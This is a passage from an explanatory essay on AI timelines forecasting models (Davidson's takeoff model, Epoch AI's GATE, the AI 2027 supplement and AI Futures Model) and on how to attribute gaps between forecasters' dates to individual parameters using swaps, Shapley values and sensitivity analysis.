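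The rewritten version also makes a disputable assumption. If the tasks above 20% turned out to be close together in difficulty, Davidson would expect those below 20% to be closer together too, and the rewritten version rules that out. But his original thresholds don't match his views either. His report says the distance from 1% to 20% is probably at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, whereas the best-guess settings make it less than half as large.

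In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson presented lessons that he thought would hold even for people who reject the framework. One, which the critic also disputed, was that for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. This is true in the model if the user changes only the FLOP gap. But when the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ from −0.5 to −1.25, and removed the option of letting an AI think for longer to make up for less training, takeoff became slower and full automation came later.

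Here the equations stayed the same, and changing the inputs caused the reversal. Someone who expects practical obstacles to slow automation has a reason to change all three inputs together, so testing the gap alone would misrepresent their view.

### GATE: an economy that decides how much to invest

Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has the same loop from compute to automation and back as Davidson's. The main change is that *GATE* replaces his hand-set investment rules with investment calculated from the return it brings. An imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital and AI, and divides the AI budget between chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computation between training AI and running it.

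The planner chooses whatever maximises the welfare of an average household over all future years:

total welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption, n is population growth, β is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how reluctant they are to accept uneven consumption over time. If β is high, the planner consumes more now and invests less in AI, and automation comes later. Two users who agree on every technical fact about AI could therefore get different dates because they disagree about how much people value the future.

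The economy's output depends on three inputs:

output = (effective labour)^(1 − α − μ) × (capital)^α × (land and other fixed resources)^μ

The model combines people and AI systems into effective labour with the same kind of equation that Davidson used. Setting μ above zero makes land a bottleneck that automation cannot remove, because the supply of land is fixed.

The research equations are close to Davidson's too, but Epoch AI writes them as growth rates:

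growth of FLOP per dollar = θ × (FLOP per dollar)^(−φ) × (yearly research spending)^λ

For hardware, λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling the yearly research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The ratio λ/φ is 5.2, taken from Davidson. Another term reduces growth to zero as chips approach physical limits. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is also expensive, and the cost rises much more steeply than it does for ordinary capital.

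The playground starts from default values, which users can change within permitted ranges or replace with sets of low, median or high estimates. The graphs update immediately. Users can save several runs and compare them side by side, which is useful for two people who want to exchange inputs. They can also switch on additions to the basic model, including one in which displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. In another, investors are unsure how much of the economy AI will ever be able to automate, and learn as AI progresses. Without that addition, the planner knows the whole course of automation in advance, which leads to earlier and heavier investment.

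A value from one model can't always be used in the other. In the documentation for GATE, Epoch AI defines the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the training requirement. With the default fraction of 55% and a requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, the gap is about six orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's four. If a user raises the requirement without changing the fraction, the gap widens.

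The extra economics makes GATE harder to use for settling a disagreement about dates. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs are not the organisation's forecasts, and that its quantitative predictions are much less reliable than the general patterns. The computer searches for the planner's best choices by making repeated small improvements, and for some settings the search fails. A failed search could therefore explain a strange date from unusual inputs, so users should check whether slightly different inputs give a similar date. *GATE* also acknowledges that the planner represents rival companies poorly, because it coordinates everyone's investment for the common good.

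### Spreadsheets, playgrounds and open code

These models reach the public in three forms, and each allows a critic to do different things.

| | Spreadsheet | Playground | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a value | Type in a cell | Enter a number, sometimes within limits | Edit a parameter file |
| Change an equation | Edit the formula in a copy | Only where the designers provided a switch | Rewrite the function |
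| Find a mistake | Follow the formulas from cell to cell | Look for outputs that make no sense | Read the program and compare it with the write-up |
| Reproduce a result | Open the author's completed copy | Load a preset, if the site has not changed | Run the saved version with the original inputs |

A playground is the easiest way to find out which parameter matters, because it takes no technical skill, but it is a poor way to find out why. A user of takeoffspeeds.com could notice wake-up moving in the wrong direction, but the reason was in a few lines of code that fix the thresholds. Epoch AI had also published that code, so the critic could read it, change it and measure the difference.

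Published equations help a critic even without the code. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI says that if a year's investment equals the existing stock of capital, about 70% of the money is lost to the cost of expanding so fast. The equation for ordinary capital gives a loss of about 27%. Epoch seems to have mistaken the share that survives for the share lost. This error in the explanation does not affect the simulation, but it could lead a user to pick the wrong value for the parameter that controls the loss.

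Jurkovic and Lifland published the program behind the *AI 2027* forecasts as *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, and they invite others to run it with their own parameters or extend it. A user edits a text file of inputs, then runs one of several short programs, with one for each of the two timelines forecasting methods and another for takeoff. The instructions list known omissions, such as growth in training compute during takeoff.

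This freedom only helps people who know what to look for. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a reader describes looking briefly at the timelines code. One option made progress *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling of an AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. The reader found this suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but did not notice how strange the curve was, or several other problems that the blogger titotal later documented.

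Reading the program line by line also showed that the simulation never used a curve described in the write-up. The curve was fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research skills, to estimate when AI would match the best human performance. The simulation instead drew that date from a range each forecaster had entered by judgement, and those ranges differed noticeably from the fitted result. Anyone comparing two forecasters' outputs needed to know that the date was a judgement and that they could swap one forecaster's range for the other's.

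Open code also makes it easier to reproduce an old result, if someone keeps the old version. Jurkovic and Lifland kept the original timelines program and its May 2025 revision in separate folders, so a critic can run both with the same inputs and see what the revision changed. A website usually shows only its current version. For the Full Takeoff Model, Open Philanthropy's summary gives a median date of 2043 for full automation and a takeoff of 2.9 years, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years. Two people citing "Davidson's model" could therefore quote dates two years apart without changing any inputs.

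## The AI 2027 timelines supplement and the AI Futures Model

Cotra, Davidson and Epoch AI start from the amount of computation needed to train an advanced AI. The *AI 2027* timelines supplement starts from what existing AI could do on tests, and estimates how long it would take to reach an AI that can replace programmers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, this happens in 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top human experts when he and his co-authors began the scenario's first draft in January 2024. When they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028.

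The timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), came out with the AI 2027 scenario. It used two methods to estimate when a leading AI company would have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer with 5% of the company's computing power.

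### Extending the time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had just published time horizons for models going back to 2019. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The time horizon method extends METR's trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. It then adds time for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies have better models internally than they have released.

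Lifland and Jurkovic each entered their own values, with 80% ranges for most of them. They used the same values for everything except the required horizon and the shape of the trend:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon required | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
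| Chance that each doubling is quicker than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

The required horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month projects at a real company could probably take over the company's coding. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were often new to the code. On problems in METR's own software, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than usual. Jurkovic pointed out that the people METR timed had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes when METR scored them like an AI. An AI with a horizon of a month or two might therefore already be better than human programmers.

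By a hand calculation, the choice of required horizon could move the arrival of a superhuman coder by more than two years. Lifland's requirement of 10 years is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. At 4.5 months per doubling, with the two small adjustments, that gives an arrival in mid-2031. Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away, which gives early 2029.

The simulation gave much earlier dates because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research long before it could replace programmers. With Lifland's median inputs and a constant doubling time, it put the superhuman coder in September 2028, almost three years before the date calculated by hand. Much of the later revision to the model concerned the assumption of an early speedup.

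### Adding up the gaps

The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts when AI does as well on METR's RE-Bench test as the best human would with eight hours per task. Such an AI would still fall short of a superhuman coder in several ways. Each forecaster estimated how many months it would take to close each gap if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. The simulation adds these times together, then shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

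Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, entered values too. These are the median estimates, in months:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
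| Doing all this quickly and cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulation's typical totals are longer because each gap is more likely to be far above its median than far below it. FutureSearch expected AI to learn month-long projects sooner than Lifland did, but expected every other gap to take longer to close.

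Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed most about feedback. On RE-Bench, an AI can check its score whenever it likes. FutureSearch noted that AI agents did this 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts, but expected AI to have closed this gap by the time it could handle long projects and large codebases. It still foresaw other difficulties, including planning without easily obtained feedback and weighing the unclear, changing goals of dozens of people in an organisation. Lifland thought that an AI capable of very large coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He still put the upper end of his range at 45 months, because AI had repeatedly improved faster on easily checked tests than in real use.

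### The forecasters' medians

The supplement gives these median years for the superhuman coder:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | not estimated |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The uncertainty around the medians is large. Lifland's 80% range for the benchmarks-and-gaps method ran from 2025 to beyond 2050. FutureSearch added about a year to its model-based forecast, and *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives the main reasons: governments might intervene, and AI companies might run into trouble or might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

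Lifland and Jurkovic got the same year from the time horizon method, although Lifland's required horizon was about 80 times longer. Simulated progress speeds up so much at long horizons that most of the extra length adds little time. Someone who saw only the dates would have thought they agreed about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

Lifland put much more weight on benchmarks and gaps, because it lists the remaining obstacles separately instead of combining them all into one very long horizon. Kokotajlo also found it persuasive, and in February 2025 he gave it as the main reason for moving his median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028. He suspected, however, that recent events, such as slower progress from larger training runs, had made him more receptive to it.

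### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model in December 2025. It also replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, which does not have to be nearly as fast or cheap. The new model simulates research at a leading AI company, using two main equations:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(−β)

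*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. *Experiment throughput* is the rate at which the company can run experiments, which depends on its human or AI programmers and its computing power. The parameter β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. More efficient software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research.

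**Automating coding.** This stage uses METR's time horizon trend, the time horizon required for the Automated Coder, an estimate of how much AI already speeds up programmers, and projections of the company's compute and workforce. The model calculates how the time horizon grows with effective compute instead of with time. It then extends that relationship to the required horizon to find how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. An S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each lower level of effective compute.

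As AI takes over more coding, the company can run experiments faster, and effective compute grows faster too. The stage outputs the date of the Automated Coder. Until August 2026, the forecasters used only time horizons to set the effective compute required for the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they then began to combine time horizons with two other methods.

**Automating research taste.** Once AI does all the coding, human researchers still decide which experiments to run. The second stage's inputs are the AI's research taste at that point, how quickly it improves with effective compute, and how much human researchers differ in taste. With Lifland's inputs, the best human researchers get 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at the beginning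 and faster once AI overtakes most of the staff. The output is the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that matches the best human researcher and can run the whole research process.

**Self-improvement after full automation.** The last stage uses the rate at which AI's research taste improves, β, and the growth of the company's computing power. It gives dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and for superintelligence.

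How fast this happens depends partly on whether AI's taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose coding and computation stay fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by a factor of 2^m. Software efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to (software efficiency)^(m − β), and

time for the next doubling of taste ÷ time for the last one = 2^(β/m − 1)

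If m is larger than β, each doubling is quicker than the last, and progress can accelerate without any more computation. Lifland's December medians were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which make each doubling take about 20% longer than the one before. But he was uncertain enough that the doublings became quicker in 38% of his simulations. Growth in computation speeds up takeoff in both cases.

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about this rate of improvement. On the model website's scale, Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Raising m by the ratio of 3.0 to 2.1 takes it from 0.248 to about 0.35, which is above β, so each doubling becomes about 7% quicker than the last. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that, with Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing 3.0 with 2.1 lengthened the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1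 year to 1.75 years.

The model's detail makes it harder to check. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters. One of them, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa also questioned some smaller choices. The curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do levels off at 105% so that it passes 100% at some point, and he thought this number somewhat arbitrary.

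His own model has eight parameters and uses neither time horizons nor research taste. It assumes that AI never fully automates AI research and that people's work on the remaining tasks limits overall progress. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in late 2032. This supports the conclusion that AI could automate most research by the early 2030s, but a model without time horizons can't help resolve disagreements about which horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project makes its own model's many parameters easier to manage by putting the five most important on the front of its website and most of the others in an advanced section.

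### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the old time horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if successive doublings became quicker. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The group attributed the difference of about five years to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
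| Less speed-up from AI before it can replace programmers | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computation and human staff | 1 year |
| Treating computation for experiments as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year delay came partly from a conceptual mistake. The old model implied that if AI doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast for as long as the doubling lasted. But software becomes harder to improve, as Davidson's model had already assumed. Suppose yearly research has been growing steadily and AI suddenly doubles it. Software improves twice as fast at first, but by the time yearly research has doubled again, software is improving only a third faster than it would have without AI, and the advantage keeps shrinking.

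Lifland first corrected for this in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson. The correction moved the median 13 months later for the time horizon method and 8 months later for the benchmarks and gaps method. With several smaller changes, the time horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the benchmarks and gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland made further corrections after titotal's critique.

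There was also a bug in the code. The old model used a *progress multiplier*, the factor by which AI speeds up improvements in algorithms. Suppose the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Since a multiplier of 1 means that AI adds nothing, Lifland and Jurkovic intended to interpolate only the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The program interpolated the whole multiplier instead. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the two calculations give:

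intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

actual: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

At the halfway point, the simulated AI therefore tripled the pace of algorithmic progress when it should have nearly doubled it. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this made the median about nine months too early. The bug accounts for only half of the excess speed-up from early AI. The other half came from the intended formula, which gave a higher estimate than the new model of what AI could contribute before it replaced programmers.

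Lifland and Jurkovic could not have found either mistake by exchanging inputs, because they and FutureSearch all used the same flawed calculation.

New evidence about AI accounts for much less of the revision. About 0.6 years, roughly an eighth of the five, came from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's old inputs had predicted. Measured from September 2028, the old model's date with a constant doubling time, the total revision is only three and a quarter years, but the evidence still accounts for less than a fifth of it. The dates moved mostly because the forecasters changed how they calculated, so anyone who took the new dates as a sign that AI had fallen far behind expectations in 2025 was mostly mistaken.

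### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's inputs in the April 2026 update

New evidence had a larger effect over the next few months. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project updated both forecasters' inputs and left the main equations alone:

| | Kokotajlo, December | Kokotajlo, April | Lifland, December | Lifland, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the horizon to double | 5.5 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
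| 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder | 3 years | 1 year | 125 years | 125 years |
| Median forecast for the Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

The December forecasts here come from the group's April update. When the group launched the model, Kokotajlo gave 2030 and Lifland mid-2032, so the update may slightly understate how far their forecasts moved.

Both shortened the doubling time because a new version of METR's test showed a faster trend, and because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the rapid growth that began in 2024. Lifland shortened it less because he gave more weight to the possibility that growth would return towards the older, slower trend.

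Kokotajlo's other change relied more on judgement. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this alone would bring the Automated Coder forward by about six months. A good coding model is some evidence that AI needs a shorter horizon to replace programmers than he had thought, but it isn't a measurement of the horizon required.

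A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that Lifland's requirement of 125 years was too high and 10 should be enough, since an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only 10 years of programming. Lifland kept it at 125. His original estimate of 10 years already included a large allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, so much of the disagreement could be about how well those tasks represent a programmer's job. The reader's point would be a strong objection if Lifland expected companies to give AI century-long projects.

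The group also considered evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Events were unfolding at about 65% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and if that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

In all, Kokotajlo's forecast moved about a year and a half earlier and Lifland's nearly two years. These are large changes for one quarter, but much smaller than the five years by which the old model's date had moved later. The two forecasters were still about two years apart, because both had concluded from the evidence that AI was improving faster but they had not moved closer on the time horizon required.

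Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded to the update by saying that his views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. His median for the full automation of AI research was early 2031. Another reader asked for his median for each of the model's adjustable parameters, which would have shown whether his inputs were also between theirs. After examining his numbers more closely, Greenblatt found that his first description was not very accurate. He was close to Lifland on both main milestones, but expected the Automated Coder somewhat sooner and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything somewhat later. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than Lifland did, while Kokotajlo expected a faster one than Lifland.

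## How to divide a gap between two dates among the parameters

Two forecasters who run the same model can work out how many months of their disagreement come from each input. This is easy if they differ on only one input. If they differ on several, the answer depends on how they calculate it, including which input they swap first.

### A model with three parameters

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a model small enough to run on a pocket calculator. It forecasts the Automated Coder from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model tracks only the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

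months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for present uplift, 5 months for the doubling time, and 20 for uplift at the Automated Coder. The part of uplift above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Along the way, uplift reaches 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty.

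Kokotajlo had to use judgement for all three values. He chose the present uplift from studies and surveys that disagree widely. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, but he lengthened it to 5, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. His value therefore contains some of Lifland's opinion, and swapping it for Lifland's would understate how differently the two read the evidence. For the last value, the uplift at the Automated Coder, he started from the full AI Futures Model, which gives 32 in the median case. He lowered this to 20 because the full model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 would add only three and a half months.

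A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that AI making programmers more productive, by however much, is no evidence that it could work without them. The simple model offers no way to answer this objection, because the user just enters the uplift at which AI can take over. In the full model, the Automated Coder arrives when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, and the model calculates the uplift at that point. Users of the full model therefore can't swap their values for this uplift with each other.

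These forecasts are already out of date. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The August inputs still illustrate how the arithmetic works.

### Changing one input at a time

Suppose a more sceptical forecaster enters a present uplift of 1.5, a doubling time of 7 months, and an uplift of 30 at the Automated Coder. These inputs give a wait of 41 months, until January 2030. That was also Lifland's all-things-considered median in August, but these are not his inputs. Her date and Kokotajlo's are 19.8 months apart.

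To find out why, start with Kokotajlo's inputs and replace one of them with hers, then put it back and replace the next:

| Input taken from the sceptic | Wait in months | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 0 |
| Present uplift of 1.5 instead of 2 | 26.2 | 5.0 |
| Doubling time of 7 months instead of 5 | 29.7 | 8.5 |
| Uplift of 30 at the Automated Coder instead of 20 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| All three | 41.0 | 19.8 |

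The three separate effects add up to 3.2 months less than the gap. The remaining months come from an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when two inputs change together. The sceptic expects 1.61 more doublings than Kokotajlo and expects each doubling to take two months longer. Multiplying these differences gives 3.2 months, which can't be assigned to any single parameter. Similarly, making a rectangle both longer and wider adds a corner that neither change would add alone.

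The sceptic could do the same experiment by replacing her inputs one at a time with Kokotajlo's. Present uplift would then account for 7.0 months, the doubling time for 11.7 and the final uplift for 4.3, which add up to 3.2 months more than the gap. Kokotajlo could attribute 8.5 months of their disagreement to the doubling time and she could attribute 11.7, and both calculations would be correct.

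### Changing inputs in sequence

When Lifland compared his inputs with Kokotajlo's in April, he replaced the doubling time and left it in place while he replaced the required horizon. Nothing is left over with this method, because each change picks up its interactions with the changes before it. But the split now depends on the order. For Kokotajlo and the sceptic, there are six possible orders:

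| Order of replacement | Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time first (two orders) | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Doubling time last (two orders) | 5.0 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Present uplift, doubling time, final uplift | 5.0 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| Final uplift, doubling time, present uplift | 7.0 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| Average of all six orders | 6.0 | 10.1 | 3.7 |

The doubling time accounts for the largest share of the gap in every order, so the two should discuss it first whichever method they use. Its share ranges from 43% to 59%, so a claim that it explains exactly half the gap would be harder to defend.

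If Lifland had replaced the required horizon first, the split would have been roughly 5.6 months for the doubling time and 12.4 for the horizon, instead of 4 and 14. This assumes that the horizon's effect is proportional to the doubling time. The horizon would still have been the main source of the gap.

### Averaging over every order

The last row of the table uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group whose members achieve more together than separately. Each input's *Shapley value* is its average contribution to the gap over every possible order of changing the inputs from one forecaster's to the other's. The values add up to the whole gap and are the same whichever forecaster's inputs are the starting point.

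In this example, averaging has the same effect as splitting each interaction equally between its two inputs. The interaction between the doubling time and the present uplift accounts for 2.0 months, so each input gets 1.0. The interaction between the doubling time and the final uplift accounts for another 1.2 months, so each gets 0.6. The equal split is a convention and doesn't follow from any fact about AI.

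The calculation requires running the model once for every combination of the two parties' inputs. That means 8 runs for three parameters, 32 for the five main sliders on the AI Futures Model's website, and 8.6 billion for all 33 parameters that Kwa counted. Users of a large model can reduce the number of runs by treating related parameters as one, or by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which the parameters can be changed.

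The AI Futures Project's breakdown of its five-year revision probably also depends on the order in which the parameters are changed. For example, slower growth in computation should add more time to the forecast in a model where AI contributes less to its own development. The figures are rough enough that the order may not matter, but they probably aren't four independent measurements.

### Measuring sensitivity

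A *sensitivity analysis* measures how much a model's output changes with each input, and it needs only one forecaster's inputs. The simplest kind changes one input at a time by a standard amount. With Kokotajlo's inputs, a 10% longer doubling time adds 2.1 months to the wait, a 10% lower present uplift adds 1.6, and a 10% higher final uplift adds 0.7.

These small changes can miss a large effect at values further away. If present uplift is 4, the average that Anthropic employees reported in a survey, the wait is 13 months. At 1.2 it is 33 months, and at 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, it is 44. An error of 0.1 in present uplift therefore matters much more when the true value is close to 1 than when it is 4.

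The effect of changing one parameter at a time also depends on the values of the others. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Kokotajlo switched from an accelerating time horizon trend to one with a constant doubling time, which moved his date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Users who made the same change to the website's default inputs, which were Lifland's at the time, got dates in the 2040s. With a doubling time of about four months, Kokotajlo's constant trend gave 2030.

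For the eight-parameter model he published with METR, Kwa varied each input while drawing the others at random from their ranges, which gives the input's typical effect instead of its effect from one starting point. The date when AI would automate 99% of AI research depended most on β, which sets how quickly software gets harder to improve, and on the slowness of automation, meaning how much more capable AI must become to take over a given further share of the work. The division of research progress between labour and computation had little effect, because both grow quickly in the model.

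Kwa's analysis also shows that a separate curve for each parameter is incomplete, because it leaves out how late the date would be with both parameters at the top of their ranges. A β of 0.9, near the top of his range, moved the median date only to 2034. Slow automation alone moved it to 2036 only if AI had to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating half the work to automating 73%. He concluded that a date after 2036 would require high values of both.

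*Variance-based* analysis takes such combinations into account. Variance measures how widely the results spread around their average. The analysis calculates how much of it would disappear, on average, if the user learned the true value of one input:

share due to an input = variance of the average output for each value of that input ÷ total variance of the output

Suppose someone is undecided between Kokotajlo and the sceptic and, for each parameter independently, gives each side's value a 50% chance, so that all eight combinations are equally likely. The doubling time then accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, present uplift for just under a quarter, and the final uplift for 9%. Interactions account for the remaining 1%.

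The doubling time gets a larger share here than the 51% from the Shapley values, because variance uses squared differences, which give more weight to large effects. The shares also don't show whether raising an input makes the date earlier or later. They depend on the ranges the user enters, and the usual formulas assume the inputs are independent.

### Finding a crux

A parameter is a crux only if it has a large effect on the output and the parties disagree about it. As a rough guide,

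months due to a parameter ≈ months per unit of the parameter × difference between the parties' values

In Lifland's April comparison, each extra month of doubling time delayed the Automated Coder by eight months, but he and Kokotajlo differed by only half a month on the doubling time. Most of the gap came from the required horizon. Each doubling of it added only two months, but their values were about seven doublings apart.

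The AI Futures Model's sensitivity analysis can help people decide where to look for a crux, but it can't identify one by itself. The website's five main sliders cover both timelines and takeoff. The date of the Automated Coder is very sensitive to the present doubling time, the required horizon, and how much easier successive doublings get. The time from there to superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed considerably about research taste, but after Lifland had replaced the two time horizon inputs, all their remaining differences together moved the Automated Coder by only one month, so arguing about taste would not have explained the gap between their dates for it.

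The parameter for how much easier doublings get can move the date by two decades, but it didn't explain the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates in April. It could be the main source of disagreement between either of them and someone who expects a constant doubling time.

An input can also rank highly in a sensitivity analysis because nobody knows its value. One parameter in the AI Futures Model sets how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. It can lengthen takeoff considerably, mostly because the forecasters' 90% range for it runs from 2 to 201. Better evidence about it would be valuable, but two people with the same wide range don't disagree about it.

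A small gap doesn't prove agreement either, because differences in the parameters can cancel out. With an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, someone who enters a present uplift of 1.5 and a doubling time of 5 months gets a wait of 26 months, and so does someone who enters a present uplift of 2 and a doubling time of a little over 6 months. If a study then showed that present uplift was 2, the first person's wait would fall to 21 months and the second's would stay the same.

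The crux also depends on which model the parties use. The uplift model has no required time horizon, so Kokotajlo and Lifland could not disagree about that input when they used it. Yet their all-things-considered medians were about two years apart in August, after both had begun combining uplift, time horizons and revenue. Their April disagreement about the horizon may have reflected a broader one, perhaps about how much harder a programmer's whole job is than the tasks AI can already do.

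### What comparing medians leaves out

The calculations so far use one number per parameter, but the forecasters hold distributions. In the *AI 2027* supplement, Lifland's median for the required time horizon was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, though their 80% ranges overlap from one month to two years. If both distributions are lognormal (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), as the supplement specifies, Lifland gave about a 12% chance that 1.5 months or less would be enough, while Jurkovic gave only about a 2% chance that 10 years or more would be needed. Lifland would therefore have been much less surprised by evidence for 1.5 months than Jurkovic would have been by evidence for 10 years.

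The size of a gap also depends on which part of the distributions the parties compare. These are the August all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder, including those of Brendan Halstead, the AI Futures Project's third forecaster:

| Probability that it has arrived | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
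| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Halstead agreed about the earliest plausible dates. Their medians were 14 months apart, but their 90% dates were almost 20 years apart, so they disagreed mostly about how likely a very long delay was. Swapping inputs to explain the 14-month gap between the medians would leave out that disagreement.

Inputs that depend on each other cause a more serious problem. Kokotajlo noticed this in his own experiment with a constant doubling time, writing that he was "not sure I should keep my other parameters fixed". If he became convinced that the trend was constant, he would also interpret time horizons differently, and so change his estimate of the horizon the Automated Coder needed. The five-year delay came from changing only one parameter, and his forecast might have moved by a different amount if he had revised the others too.

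The same thing could happen to the sceptic. Suppose she believes that uplift was 1.25 seven months ago. She got her doubling time of 7 months from the growth since then, in which the part above 1 doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. Now she accepts Kokotajlo's figure of 2 for present uplift. If she keeps her doubling time, her wait falls from 41 months to 34. But a rise from 1.25 to 2 means that the part above 1 doubled twice in seven months, so she should also shorten her doubling time to 3.5 months. Her wait then falls to 17 months, four months less than Kokotajlo's. Persuading her about present uplift would therefore more than close the gap, although it looked like a minor part of their disagreement.

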